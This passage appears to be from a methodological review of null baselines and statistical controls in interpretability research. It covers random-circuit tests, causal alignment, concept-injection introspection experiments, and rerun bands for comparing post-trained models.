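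A cut-off reused from a small model can also cause the opposite error, missing heads that matter in a larger one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so disabling one component may change little because others compensate. If larger models have more of this redundancy, each relevant head will have a smaller effect, and some will fall below the cut-off.

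Researchers can instead estimate a cut-off for each model. They record every head's effect on every prompt, then flip the sign of each prompt's effects with probability one half. They average the results for each head and keep the highest average. Repeating this many times shows how high the best head would score if effects were equally likely to be positive or negative. Each flip applies to all heads at once, for the same reason that the layer-pair null shuffles all layers together. But with enough prompts, even a tiny effect will pass this test, so researchers also need a minimum effect size.

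In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how strongly each head attends to the immediately preceding token in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine training seeds for each size. The highest score in a model peaked at a higher level in larger models. The number of heads could influence this trend, because the smallest model has 24 heads and the largest has 384, and the highest of more scores tends to be higher by chance. For independent standard normal scores, the expected highest rises from about 1.9 with 24 scores to about 3 with 384. Attention scores can't exceed 1, so this calculation indicates only the direction of the bias.

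One way to remove the bias is to draw 24 heads at random from each model and take the highest score among them. But if the largest model had only one strong head, a draw would include it 6% of the time. The sampled maximum therefore depends on how common strong heads are, while the full maximum indicates whether a model has any. Trott's finding about timing is less affected by the bias, because the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps at every size.

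### Tests against random circuits

Claudia Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Two serve as positive controls because they belong to networks whose weights researchers compiled from a short program, so the correct circuit is known. The other four come from trained models, and their tasks are IOI, induction (repeating what followed a sequence when it appeared earlier), greater-than (completing a date range with a later year) and docstring (naming the next variable in a Python function's documentation).

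The sufficiency test checks whether a circuit is more faithful to the full model than random circuits are. The team built each random circuit by taking a random walk through the network from the input embeddings to the output, then adding more paths until the circuit had a chosen number of edges. They used whole paths because edges picked separately might not connect the input to the output, which would make the null too easy to beat. They drew 100 random circuits for each size and tested whether the published circuit would beat more than 90% of such circuits. At the 5% significance level, it must beat at least 96 of the 100.

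The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% of the edges. These comparisons are demanding because the random circuits can be far larger than the published ones.

However, the two percentages don't show which circuits are better. A random circuit that happens to contain the published one should do about as well, and small circuits are easier to contain. If a random circuit included each edge independently with a probability of 60%, it would contain a given five-edge circuit about 8% of the time. It would have to include each edge with a probability of 95% to contain a given 50-edge circuit as often. The induction and docstring circuits are relatively small, which could explain part of the difference.

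In the knock-out test, Claudia Shi and colleagues disabled either the published circuit or a random one of the same size. Disabling the published circuit did more damage in all four cases when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When they could come from anywhere, the docstring circuit no longer passed the test. For IOI and greater-than, disabling the whole model by token replacement did less damage than disabling the circuit alone. Zero ablation didn't have this effect, so the result depends on both the circuit and the type of intervention.

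Three stricter tests check whether a circuit meets an ideal standard.

| Circuit | Performs as well as the full model | The rest of the model has no relevant information | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | conflicting reports |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

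For the first test, the circuit should outperform the full model on about half of the inputs, but the four circuits from trained models did so on only 3% to 24%. The second test checks whether the model's performance with the circuit disabled is statistically independent of its normal performance.

The third test compares removing an edge from the circuit with removing one from a random path that researchers have added to the circuit. The paper's main results list the docstring circuit as passing, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of that circuit's edges differed significantly from the random ones. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

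A circuit passes the first two tests when the tests detect no significant difference or dependence, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The induction circuit was tested on 40 text sequences, and Claudia Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real failure. The results also can't show how circuits change with model size. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small, the induction circuit is in a two-layer model without MLPs, and the docstring circuit is in a four-layer model without MLPs.

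### Random circuits of the same size

Extending these tests to a series of models requires a rule for the size of the random circuits in each model. Suppose a published circuit has 14 heads in GPT-2 small, and ten heads really matter for the task in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL.

| Rule | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Effect on the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of heads | 14 heads | 14 heads | relevant heads included by chance fall from 1.0 to 0.1 |
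| Equal share of heads | 14 heads | 117 heads | relevant heads included by chance stay at 1.0 |
| Equal share of edges (1%) | 325 edges | 22,350 edges | edges per component rise from 2 to 18 |

If the random circuits have the same number of heads in both models, those in the larger model contain almost nothing useful, so a 14-head circuit would stand out more in GPT-2 XL even if it were no better than the one in GPT-2 small. Using the same share of heads avoids this in the example, but only because both models have the same number of relevant heads. It also compares a 14-head circuit with random circuits of 117 heads, so it tests whether the relevant heads have become more concentrated as well as whether the circuit beats chance. Using the same share of edges gives each component in the larger model about nine times as many connections, which probably makes the random circuits much more capable.

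None of these rules is right for every claim. To show that a circuit in one model isn't an arbitrary subset, researchers can compare it with random circuits that have the same number of edges. A claim about model size needs more than one comparison per model. Like Claudia Shi and colleagues, researchers can vary the size of the random circuits and plot how often the published circuit beats them, alongside how often they contain it. If larger models' circuits beat the random ones more often at the same probability of containment, that would be better evidence of an effect of model size than a comparison at any single share of edges.

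### Following circuits across model sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four tasks through Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used gradients to estimate the importance of every edge, added edges in order of importance and kept the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the full model's performance. The search could use up to 5% of a model's edges, or about 180 edges in the smallest model and 80,000 in the largest by the counting method used above.

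The number of components in a circuit rose with model size, with correlations of 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for a task on gendered pronouns. If these correlations were computed from the six Pythia sizes in that range, only the one for greater-than is significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.81. The trend also depends on whether circuit size is measured as a count or as a share of the model. The smallest model has 54 heads and MLPs and the largest has 1,056, so a circuit that grew from 20 components to 100 would go from 37% of the model to 9%.

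Every model size had the same controls, and the main analysis included no random circuits. Faithfulness was measured against the full model, with disabled edges carrying activations from corrupted inputs. For IOI, the corrupted sentence reverses the correct answer, so an empty circuit should score about −100% of the full model's performance, not zero. A circuit that scores 80% has therefore covered 90% of the distance from the empty circuit to the full model.

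Tigges and colleagues also examined whether the IOI circuit works the same way in models of different sizes. They selected heads that scored above 10% on a test of their supposed function and whose removal lowered the logit difference. Larger models have more heads, so using the same 10% cut-off for every model could select more false positives as size increases. Requiring that removal lower the logit difference would exclude only about half of them, because removing an irrelevant head is as likely to raise the logit difference slightly as to lower it.

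In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the heads that directly promote the right name or suppress the wrong one accounted for over 70% of the effect of disabling all the components that could act at that step. A random tenth of the heads would account for about 10% if their effects added up, so chance is unlikely to explain such a high share. Testing whether the share changes with model size is harder and would require random sets with as many heads as were selected in each model.

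### Causal alignment and random networks

Random-circuit controls keep the trained weights, while the random-weight null, used above for SAEs, replaces them with random ones. This null has raised especially serious doubts about causal alignment, which searches for a mapping between a network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested an algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) with one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then answers with the other person's name.

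1. Run the network on the sentence about Anna and Tom, and on another sentence in which the first person named is the giver.
2. Apply a reversible mapping to the activations of both sentences at a middle layer.
3. Replace half of the mapped values for the first sentence with those from the second.
4. Reverse the mapping and let the network finish its run.
5. Check whether the answer has changed from "Anna" to "Tom", as it would if someone switched the algorithm's variable.

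Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct answers on new sentence pairs. With two possible names, guessing gives 50%. Researchers train the mapping to raise this accuracy while the network's weights stay fixed.

With a flexible non-linear mapping, accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. After full training, only the two larger models learn the task. The trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models scored lower than their random versions, perhaps because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions. Subtracting each model's random null would therefore give negative scores for the two smaller models and scores of about zero for the two larger ones. Scores would appear to increase with model size, although no trained model scored above its null.

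Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a suitable mapping exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that each possible answer has some activation vector that produces it. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activations that produce it, so the network only turns the mapping's result into a word.

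The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a mapping, so a low accuracy can reflect a failed search. For the random 31-million-parameter model, the training loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped. The run lasted about 7,800 steps, so stopping it slightly early would have produced a much lower null. In a check with five training seeds of the 410-million-parameter model, the search failed on one trained network that could do the task.

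One response is to restrict the mapping to linear functions, as most earlier work did. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. Sutter and colleagues consider this suggestive, but they can't justify the restriction without assuming that networks store information linearly. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they may also learn part of the task.

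Restricting the mapping to be linear doesn't equalise its number of free parameters across model sizes either. The mapping is a matrix with d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, where d is the model's width, so it has about 33,000 for the smallest of the four models (width 256) and 524,000 for the largest (width 1,024). Each model therefore still needs its own random null.

Another restriction is to test the mapping on names that never occurred in its training data. On these names, even the non-linear mapping failed in the random 410-million-parameter model, but it still reached 100% in the trained model, where the linear mapping also did reasonably well. This suggests that the mapping for the random network had relied on memorised names, much as a probe can memorise word types. This test is the most convincing of these controls because it separates trained from random weights without assuming linearity,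 but Sutter and colleagues report it for only one model size.

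## Self-description experiments and the greater general ability of larger models

Some researchers study a model's internal states by asking the model to describe them. A larger model may do better on such a test because it has better access to its own activations, or simply because it knows more, writes more clearly and follows instructions more reliably. Comparing the score with random guessing can't separate these explanations, because chance is the same for every model. The control needs to be a task that general ability also improves, so that researchers can see whether self-description improves faster with model size.

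### An adapter for reading activations

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) built such a control in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. They recorded a model's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about factorials" and subtracted the average over all topics. They then put this vector in place of a word in a new prompt and asked the same model what that word meant. A correct answer has to come from the vector, since the new prompt doesn't mention the topic.

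An activation vector from a middle layer isn't in the form the model takes as input for a word, so an adapter first converts it using f(h) = Wh + b, where h is the activation vector, W a matrix and b a fixed vector. Pepper and colleagues trained W and b on vectors paired with written descriptions of their topics, about 17 for each of 49,637 Wikipedia topics, and left the language model unchanged. They trained one adapter for each of four Qwen-2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using vectors from the middle half of the layers.

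A separate embedding model scores each answer by comparing it with reference documents for all the topics. Recall@100 is the share of test topics for which the right document is among the 100 closest to the answer. Guessing would give about 0.2%.

In the control, named after the party game Taboo, the model receives the topic's name and has to describe the topic without using that name or an obvious synonym. The same retrieval system scores the description. The model doesn't have to interpret a vector, so its score reflects what it knows and how well it can express that knowledge.

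The Taboo score levelled off at an intermediate model size. The adapter score was lower at every size but kept rising up to 72 billion parameters, so the gap narrowed. Without an adapter, recall@100 stayed under 2% at all four sizes, so the larger models couldn't read the raw vectors either. But a score so close to zero can't measure how much general ability contributes once an adapter is in place.

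### Whether Taboo sets a ceiling

Pepper and colleagues treat the Taboo score as a ceiling on what self-description could achieve, but an adapter could in principle exceed it because its training descriptions include topic names. The adapter can lead the model to answer "factorial", which also appears in the reference document, while the Taboo player has to write something like "the product of all whole numbers up to n". A model can know a topic well and still describe it too vaguely for the retrieval system to identify it.

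The levelling off also makes the control less useful. If Taboo scores stop rising because the retrieval system confuses similar topics, they no longer track ability among the largest models. The adapter scores are further from that limit and can still rise as the models' knowledge and writing improve.

Whether self-description is catching up can also depend on how researchers compare the two scores. The table uses invented numbers.

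| | Small model | Large model | Self-description relative to the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter score | 40% | 54% | |
| Taboo score | 80% | 90% | |
| Gap | 40 points | 36 points | catches up |
| Adapter score / Taboo score | 0.50 | 0.60 | catches up |
| Adapter odds / Taboo odds | 0.17 | 0.13 | falls behind |

If the Taboo score rises or stays level, a narrower gap always means a higher ratio, so both measures give the same direction for the trend that Pepper and colleagues found. The odds, which are successes divided by failures, can give the opposite direction because they give more weight to gains near 100%. In the example, the large model halves the failures on Taboo, from 20% to 10%, but reduces those with the adapter only from 60% to 46%. A ratio is appropriate if Taboo measures the share of topics that a model could describe. If Taboo is just another task with a maximum score,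 neither the gap nor the ratio is clearly right.

Pepper and colleagues also compared the adapters on only the 1,559 topics for which all four models' Taboo descriptions retrieved the right document first. This is a better control for knowledge, because every model can describe every topic in the set. But the adapters still differ in size, since W has about 12.8 million weights for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26.2 million for each of the next two sizes, which have the same width.

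At each model's best layer, the right topic ranked first for 39.9% of topics with the 14-billion-parameter model but only 32.3% with the 32-billion-parameter model. Pepper and colleagues suggest that the equal adapter size and the larger model's unusually early best layer may be reasons for this. When they averaged over the middle layers, larger models again scored higher.

A linear probe could help separate how well the model can describe a vector from how much information the vector contains. On a different task with Llama-3.1-8B, Pepper and colleagues trained probes to map activations directly to the embedding model's space. The best probe identified an unstated intermediate answer in 67% of cases, compared with 73% for the adapter at its best layer. If probes on the four Qwen models improved as fast as the adapters, the trend would come from richer activations rather than better self-description.

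### Concept injection

Concept injection tests whether a model can detect a change to its activations. Anthropic announced the first results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), and Lindsey (2026) gives the details in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey tells a model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. On some trials, Lindsey adds a vector for a word such as "dust" to the residual stream. A trial counts as a success if the model coherently reports an injection before mentioning the concept, then names the concept correctly.

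At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Trials without an injection are the null condition, and Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 of them. Some versions trained to avoid refusals often claimed an injection when there was none. Base models, which had not been trained as assistants, also did this often, and none had more successes than false alarms.

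Random vectors test how often a model responds to any disturbance of its activations. Detecting one isn't a false alarm, because the researcher did change the activations. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4.

Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models tested, which suggests that detection improves with capability. But among the other Claude models, performance was only weakly related to capability. The models also differ in many ways besides size, including how Anthropic trained them to answer questions about themselves.

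### How more detections can mean worse detection

A model can detect more injections simply by answering yes more often. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from sensitivity. It assumes that each trial produces an internal signal that varies along a bell curve, and that the model answers yes when the signal exceeds a threshold. An injection raises the average signal. Sensitivity, or d′ (d-prime), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

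d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve. In an invented comparison, the large model detects more injections than the small one but also gives more false alarms.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 30% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| z(hit rate) | −0.52 | −0.13 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.28 | −0.52 |
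| d′ | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| d′ with the small model's false-alarm rate | 0.76 | 1.16 |

The large model is worse at distinguishing the two kinds of trial, but it appears better if a researcher reuses the small model's false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is therefore part of the null and has to be measured on the same model as the hit rate.

A rate of zero causes a further problem because z(0) is minus infinity. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of trials. For 20 hits in 100 injection trials, the corrected d′ is 1.75 with no false alarms in 100 control trials, but 1.31 with none in 30. Two models with identical observed rates can therefore get different scores only because one had more control trials.

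### False alarms in open models

Later experiments with large open models also found few false alarms under the standard prompt. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among usable answers, Qwen detected 4% to 54% of the injections and Llama 4% to 32%, depending on the layer. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), although zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

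*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average detection rate of 38% for Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model. The model gave no false alarms when prompts numbered the trial from 1 to 10, but the label "Trial 30" reliably made it claim to detect apples. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that adding a document favourable to introspection raised the false-alarm rate of Llama-3.3-70B to 97% and cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A comparison of model sizes under a single prompt may therefore reflect how each model responds to that wording.

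Trials without an injection can also underestimate false alarms, because the injection itself may push a model towards "yes". In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B about injected thoughts and also asked it factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injections shifted both kinds of answer towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount, with a correlation of 0.999. Lindsey had found no such bias in Opus 4.1.

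Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias towards "yes" in their two models, but they did find some prompt-specific bias. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they themselves had. Even at a layer where this problem was small, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials at one injection strength. It detected real injections more often than that, so some of the effect remained, but 29% is a more demanding baseline than zero.

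### Detection and naming at different sizes

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran several controls on six models that process both images and text. In one control, they injected a concept and asked the model for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. This measured how often the injection made the model name the concept under an unrelated prompt.

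| Model | False alarms without injection | Detects a concept | Detects a random vector | Names the concept | Names it without being asked about thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 of 151 | 2.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28 of 151 | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | not measurable |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 of 151 | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 150 of 151 | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
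| Gemma-3-27B | 1 of 151 | 44.7% | 0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 51 | 28.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |

Only Gemma named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than in the control. In the Qwen3.5 family, detection rose from 2.7% in the small model to 28% in the large one, but both named the concept less often than in the control. An eight-billion-parameter model had the highest detection rate, so the table as a whole shows no clear size trend.

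The false-alarm column can't be used directly in the d′ formula because all of InternVL's and LLaVA's false alarms came from pictures of objects. The injection trials used a blank grey image, on which neither model gave a false alarm. Combining the two columns would give InternVL a strongly negative d′ because the images differed.

Hahami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no answers by asking which of several sentences contained the injection. They tested six Llama and Gemma models and conclude that this ability generally grows with size. With five sentences (20% by chance), Llama-3B scored about 65% and Llama-8B about 88% at the best layer and strength, while Llama-1B never exceeded chance. With ten sentences (10% by chance), the averages over all settings were 9.6% for Llama-1B, 14.4% for Llama-3B and 16.8% for Llama-8B. The larger models still scored higher, but by much less, so most of the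 difference depends on finding the right setting for each model.

Training can make smaller models outperform larger ones. After Hahami and colleagues trained the three Llama models to locate injections, the models averaged 60.6%, 34.7% and 28.3%, from smallest to largest. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to name concepts it hadn't encountered in training. Poor performance by a small model that hasn't been trained on the task is therefore weak evidence that small models can't do it.

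In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no useful detection of interventions in eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. In an experiment on two of them, the AUROC was 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of trials with and without an intervention. As a positive control, Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report interventions, and it answered all 200 test trials correctly. Its d′ of 5.15 is about the highest value that 100 trials of each kind allow after correcting for rates of 0 and 1. A linear probe also detected the interventions from the activations of two ordinary models, so the activations contained information that the models didn't report.

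This null result doesn't directly contradict the others, because Ferrara altered activations without adding a named concept. The main comparison also used layer 16 in every model, which is two thirds of the way through a 24-layer model but only one third of the way through a 48-layer one. The choice of layer can matter: in Gemma-3-27B, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found no correct identifications at layer 21 of 62 and the most at layer 37. But Ferrara also tested other layers in three models and again got a null result. The 0.5-billion-parameter model almost never gave an answer Ferrara could score, so its result could reflect either poor detection or failure to follow the required format.

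Concept injection still needs a control that tracks general ability as Taboo does. Researchers could insert an out-of-place word into the prompt's text instead of adding a vector to the activations, then ask the model whether it notices an insertion and what was inserted. Larger models would probably do this better too. If their advantage were as large as with injected vectors, better instruction-following could explain the size trend without any improvement in access to internal states.

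## Repeat training runs and dictionary width as controls when comparing models

Any two trained models differ partly by chance, because training usually starts from random weights and presents the data in random order. Chen and colleagues measured this variation for post-training, in which developers train a base model further, for example to call software functions.

A model diff, which compares a base model with its further-trained version, usually involves only one model of each kind. Suppose an internal score is 0.50 in the base model and 0.56 after further training. A second run of the same recipe might give 0.55, which would suggest that the recipe raises the score, or it might give 0.48. We can't tell which from the first pair of models alone. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared training recipes this way, "having assumed the noise was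 zero". Rerunning one recipe with new random seeds showed that the variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar.

### The co-activation graph

Chen and colleagues turned each model into a graph that records which internal features are active together. For Qwen3-1.7B, they built it as follows.

1. Run the model on 500 texts and record the residual stream at the last token, at layers 14 and 22.
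2. Use SAEs trained on the base model to rewrite each vector as 50 active entries from a dictionary of 32,768.
3. For each text, multiply the activity of every active entry at layer 14 by that of every active entry at layer 22. This gives up to 2,500 products, of which the 2,000 largest count.
4. Average the products over all texts. Each pair of entries is an edge, and its average product is the edge's weight.
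5. Keep the 10,000 strongest edges.

The distance between two graphs is the fraction of their combined distinct edges that appear in only one of them. For example, if two graphs have 10,300 distinct edges between them and share 9,700, the distance is 0.058. All versions of the model use the same SAEs, so an edge refers to the same two entries in every graph. An edge shows only that two entries tend to be active together, not that one causes the other.

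### Results for three kinds of post-training

The team tested three training methods on function calling. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the better of two answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards it for correct answers. The SFT and DPO runs in the table used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, here equal to 0.37% of the model's parameters. The GRPO runs updated every weight.

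| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
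| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

The second column is the rerun band, the range of distances between pairs of reruns. A run is outside the band if it is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other. The first row has five runs because it includes an earlier SFT run that wasn't used to build the band.

Every SFT run is outside the band in both models. On Qwen, this finding held when the team increased the number of reruns from four to 20. Most of the weight that SFT removed from the graph had gone to a single entry, which is active on numbers, whitespace and markup.

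In a causal test, Chen and colleagues disrupted the layer-14 entries whose edges appeared only in the SFT graph. This changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much on average as disrupting random entries did (3.5 times by the median). But the effect of disrupting these entries, relative to disrupting entries specific to the base graph, was slightly smaller in the SFT model than in the base model. They therefore claim that SFT changes which features are active together, not that it changes the mechanism.

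DPO's distances from the base are at the edge of its band, and they barely grow from 12 to 60 steps. At 29 steps, every SFT run had moved further from the base than every DPO run, with a wide gap between the two groups. This is good evidence that the two recipes differ, but it doesn't show that the training objective caused the difference, because the DPO runs also used different data and a learning rate ten times lower.

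None of the GRPO runs fell outside the band, although GRPO had raised accuracy on 100 held-out tasks by about 36 percentage points. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none. The GRPO band mixes runs of different lengths and one run with a different reward, which widens it and makes a real change harder to detect.

Even a band of differences between runs with identical recipes can hide a change that all the runs share. Suppose every run replaces the same 80 edges and another 100 of its own. Each run then differs from the base by 180 edges, but two runs differ from each other by 200, because each has 100 replacements that the other lacks. The 180-edge difference from the base therefore falls within the band, even though 80 of those edges changed in every run. In this simple model, a shared change shows up outside the band only if it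 is larger than the change unique to each run.

### Numerical precision and GPU architecture

Originally, zero, two and four DPO runs fell outside the band at 12, 29 and 60 steps, so the effect appeared to grow with training. But Chen and colleagues had built the base graph on one type of GPU and the run graphs on others. Rebuilding the base graph on a newer type, with the same weights, texts and code, moved it by 0.0367, about the distance between two reruns. When they built every graph on one GPU architecture, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim.

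They suspect that the GPUs round 16-bit numbers differently, which changes the order of edges near the cut-off of 10,000. Rounding could also explain why DPO's distance from the base stays near 0.033. Even a tiny change to the weights alters the rounding, so much of that distance may come from the measurement. Researchers could check this by adding a little random noise to the base model's weights and rebuilding its graph.

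Rounding caused another false result in the z-scores. Chen and colleagues had also compared graphs by the cosine of their edge weights, recorded to four decimal places. Across 15 pairs of GRPO runs, the cosine took only three values, 0.9989, 0.9990 and 0.9991, with a standard deviation of 0.000046. Dividing by such a small number gave SFT a z-score of −30.7 in an earlier draft. The team then adopted a precision rule, under which they score a statistic only if its standard deviation between reruns exceeds the smallest step in which it is reported, here 0.0001.

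### The apparent scaling law

The same graphs could lead to a false conclusion about concentration, which is the extent to which a few layer-22 entries receive most of the edge weight. The top 1% of active entries received 42.9% of the weight in the GRPO model and 42.7% in the base model. Shuffling the weights among the edges of the base graph would lower its share to about 33%. A researcher who compared only the GRPO model with this permutation null might wrongly credit reinforcement learning with the excess. The null rules out chance as the explanation for the concentration, but a comparison with the base model is needed to tell whether training changed it.

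The second false conclusion was about model size. An earlier draft reported that concentration rose from 51.1% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 84.0% in an 8-billion-parameter one. The 51.1% figure actually came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and measured the share of weight received by the top 1% of active entries. The 84.0% figure measured the share received by the top 1% of the whole dictionary.

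With the right model and one definition, the share still rose, from 71.1% to 84.0%. The remaining problem was dictionary width. Each graph has only 10,000 edges, and in the smaller model only 2,226 layer-22 entries receive any of them. The "top 1%" of that model's dictionary is 328 entries, or about 15% of those in use. The 8-billion-parameter model's SAE has twice as many entries, which increases the top 1% to 655.

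For example, suppose two identical graphs each have 1,000 units of weight, with 300 entries receiving 2 units each and another 2,000 receiving 0.2 units each. If we measure concentration as the share of weight in the top 328 entries of one graph and the top 655 of the other, it appears to rise from 61% to 67%, although the graphs are the same.

To remove this effect, Chen and colleagues used two measures that don't depend on the number of unused entries. One is the share received by the top 1% of active entries. The other is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all active entries receive equal weight and approaches 1 if a single entry receives nearly all of it. They kept the number of texts, the number of edges and the relative depth of the two layers the same for both models.

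| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Share received by top 1% of dictionary | 71.1% | 84.0% |
| Share received by top 1% of active entries | 42.7% | 35.2% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.728 | 0.719 |

The rise disappears under both measures. A second series of Qwen3 models, studied with transcoders, also showed no rise. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The Gini coefficient was 0.688 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.654 at 1.7 billion and 0.645 at 14 billion.

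These figures are good evidence against the scaling law but weak evidence that concentration falls with size. The control changed how the team summarised the graphs, but the larger model still had a wider dictionary. A wider dictionary may divide one common feature among several entries, which would spread the weight more evenly even if the models were no different. Training SAEs of equal width on both models would control for this.

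Width also affects how much of a dictionary a second training run reproduces. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained SAEs with new seeds and found matches for 91.8% of the entries at width 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the widest SAE also allowed twice as many active entries. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an SAE with 15 entries kept an average of 93.3% of them across seeds, compared with about 30% reported for large SAEs.

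Chen and colleagues avoid this source of variation within each diff by using the same SAEs for the base model and its descendants. Researchers who train a new SAE for each model size can't do this. If they find that two small models share 80% of their dictionary entries and two large ones share 50%, the drop may reflect only the large models' wider dictionaries. They would need to compare each figure with the share of entries common to two SAEs of the same width trained on the same model.

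### Borrowed nulls

Chen and colleagues use the term "borrowed null" for a band of reruns from one training recipe that researchers use to judge a different recipe. In their example, the original SFT run's similarity to the base model had a z-score of −19.8 against the GRPO band and −17.8 against SFT's own band.

The verdict is the same because the two bands have similar averages and widths and the SFT effect is large compared with both. But only SFT's own band shows whether SFT changes the graph more than a second SFT run would, because the GRPO band measures the variation of a different training method.

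A borrowed band would be much more misleading for full-parameter fine-tuning. The team also ran SFT on all the weights, with the same data, learning rate and number of steps as LoRA. These full-parameter reruns differed by 0.095 to 0.126, about three times as much as LoRA reruns. A full-parameter run at a distance of 0.10 from the base would be far outside the LoRA band but inside the full-parameter band. The actual full-parameter runs were 0.308 to 0.319 from the base, so they were outside both bands.

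The band also depends on the texts used to build the graphs. The GRPO runs were 0.035 to 0.039 apart on general text, but 0.18 to 0.33 apart on function-calling prompts. SFT's distance from the base on those prompts was 0.29, which is inside the wider band, so the positive control failed. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to general text.

The two models in the first table show why each model needs its own band. SFT moved the graph of Llama, the larger model, less than Qwen's, about 0.045 compared with 0.059. But Llama's reruns were also closer together, so SFT moved its graph about 1.9 times as far as a rerun did, compared with 1.6 times for Qwen. Two models from different families, with different SAEs, can't establish a trend with model size in either direction.

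### Why k reruns certify no better than 1/(k + 1)

The z-score of −17.8 is extreme, but it is not a probability. The six distances in the band are not independent because they come from only four reruns. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the p-value that holds however the distances depend on one another.

This argument requires at least two reruns (k ≥ 2). Under the null, the base model behaves like one more run of the recipe, so the base and the k reruns are k + 1 interchangeable models. A model is the odd one out if it is farther from each of the others than any two of the others are from each other. If all k reruns are outside the band, the base is the odd one out.

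1. Because the models are interchangeable, each has the same chance of being the odd one out.
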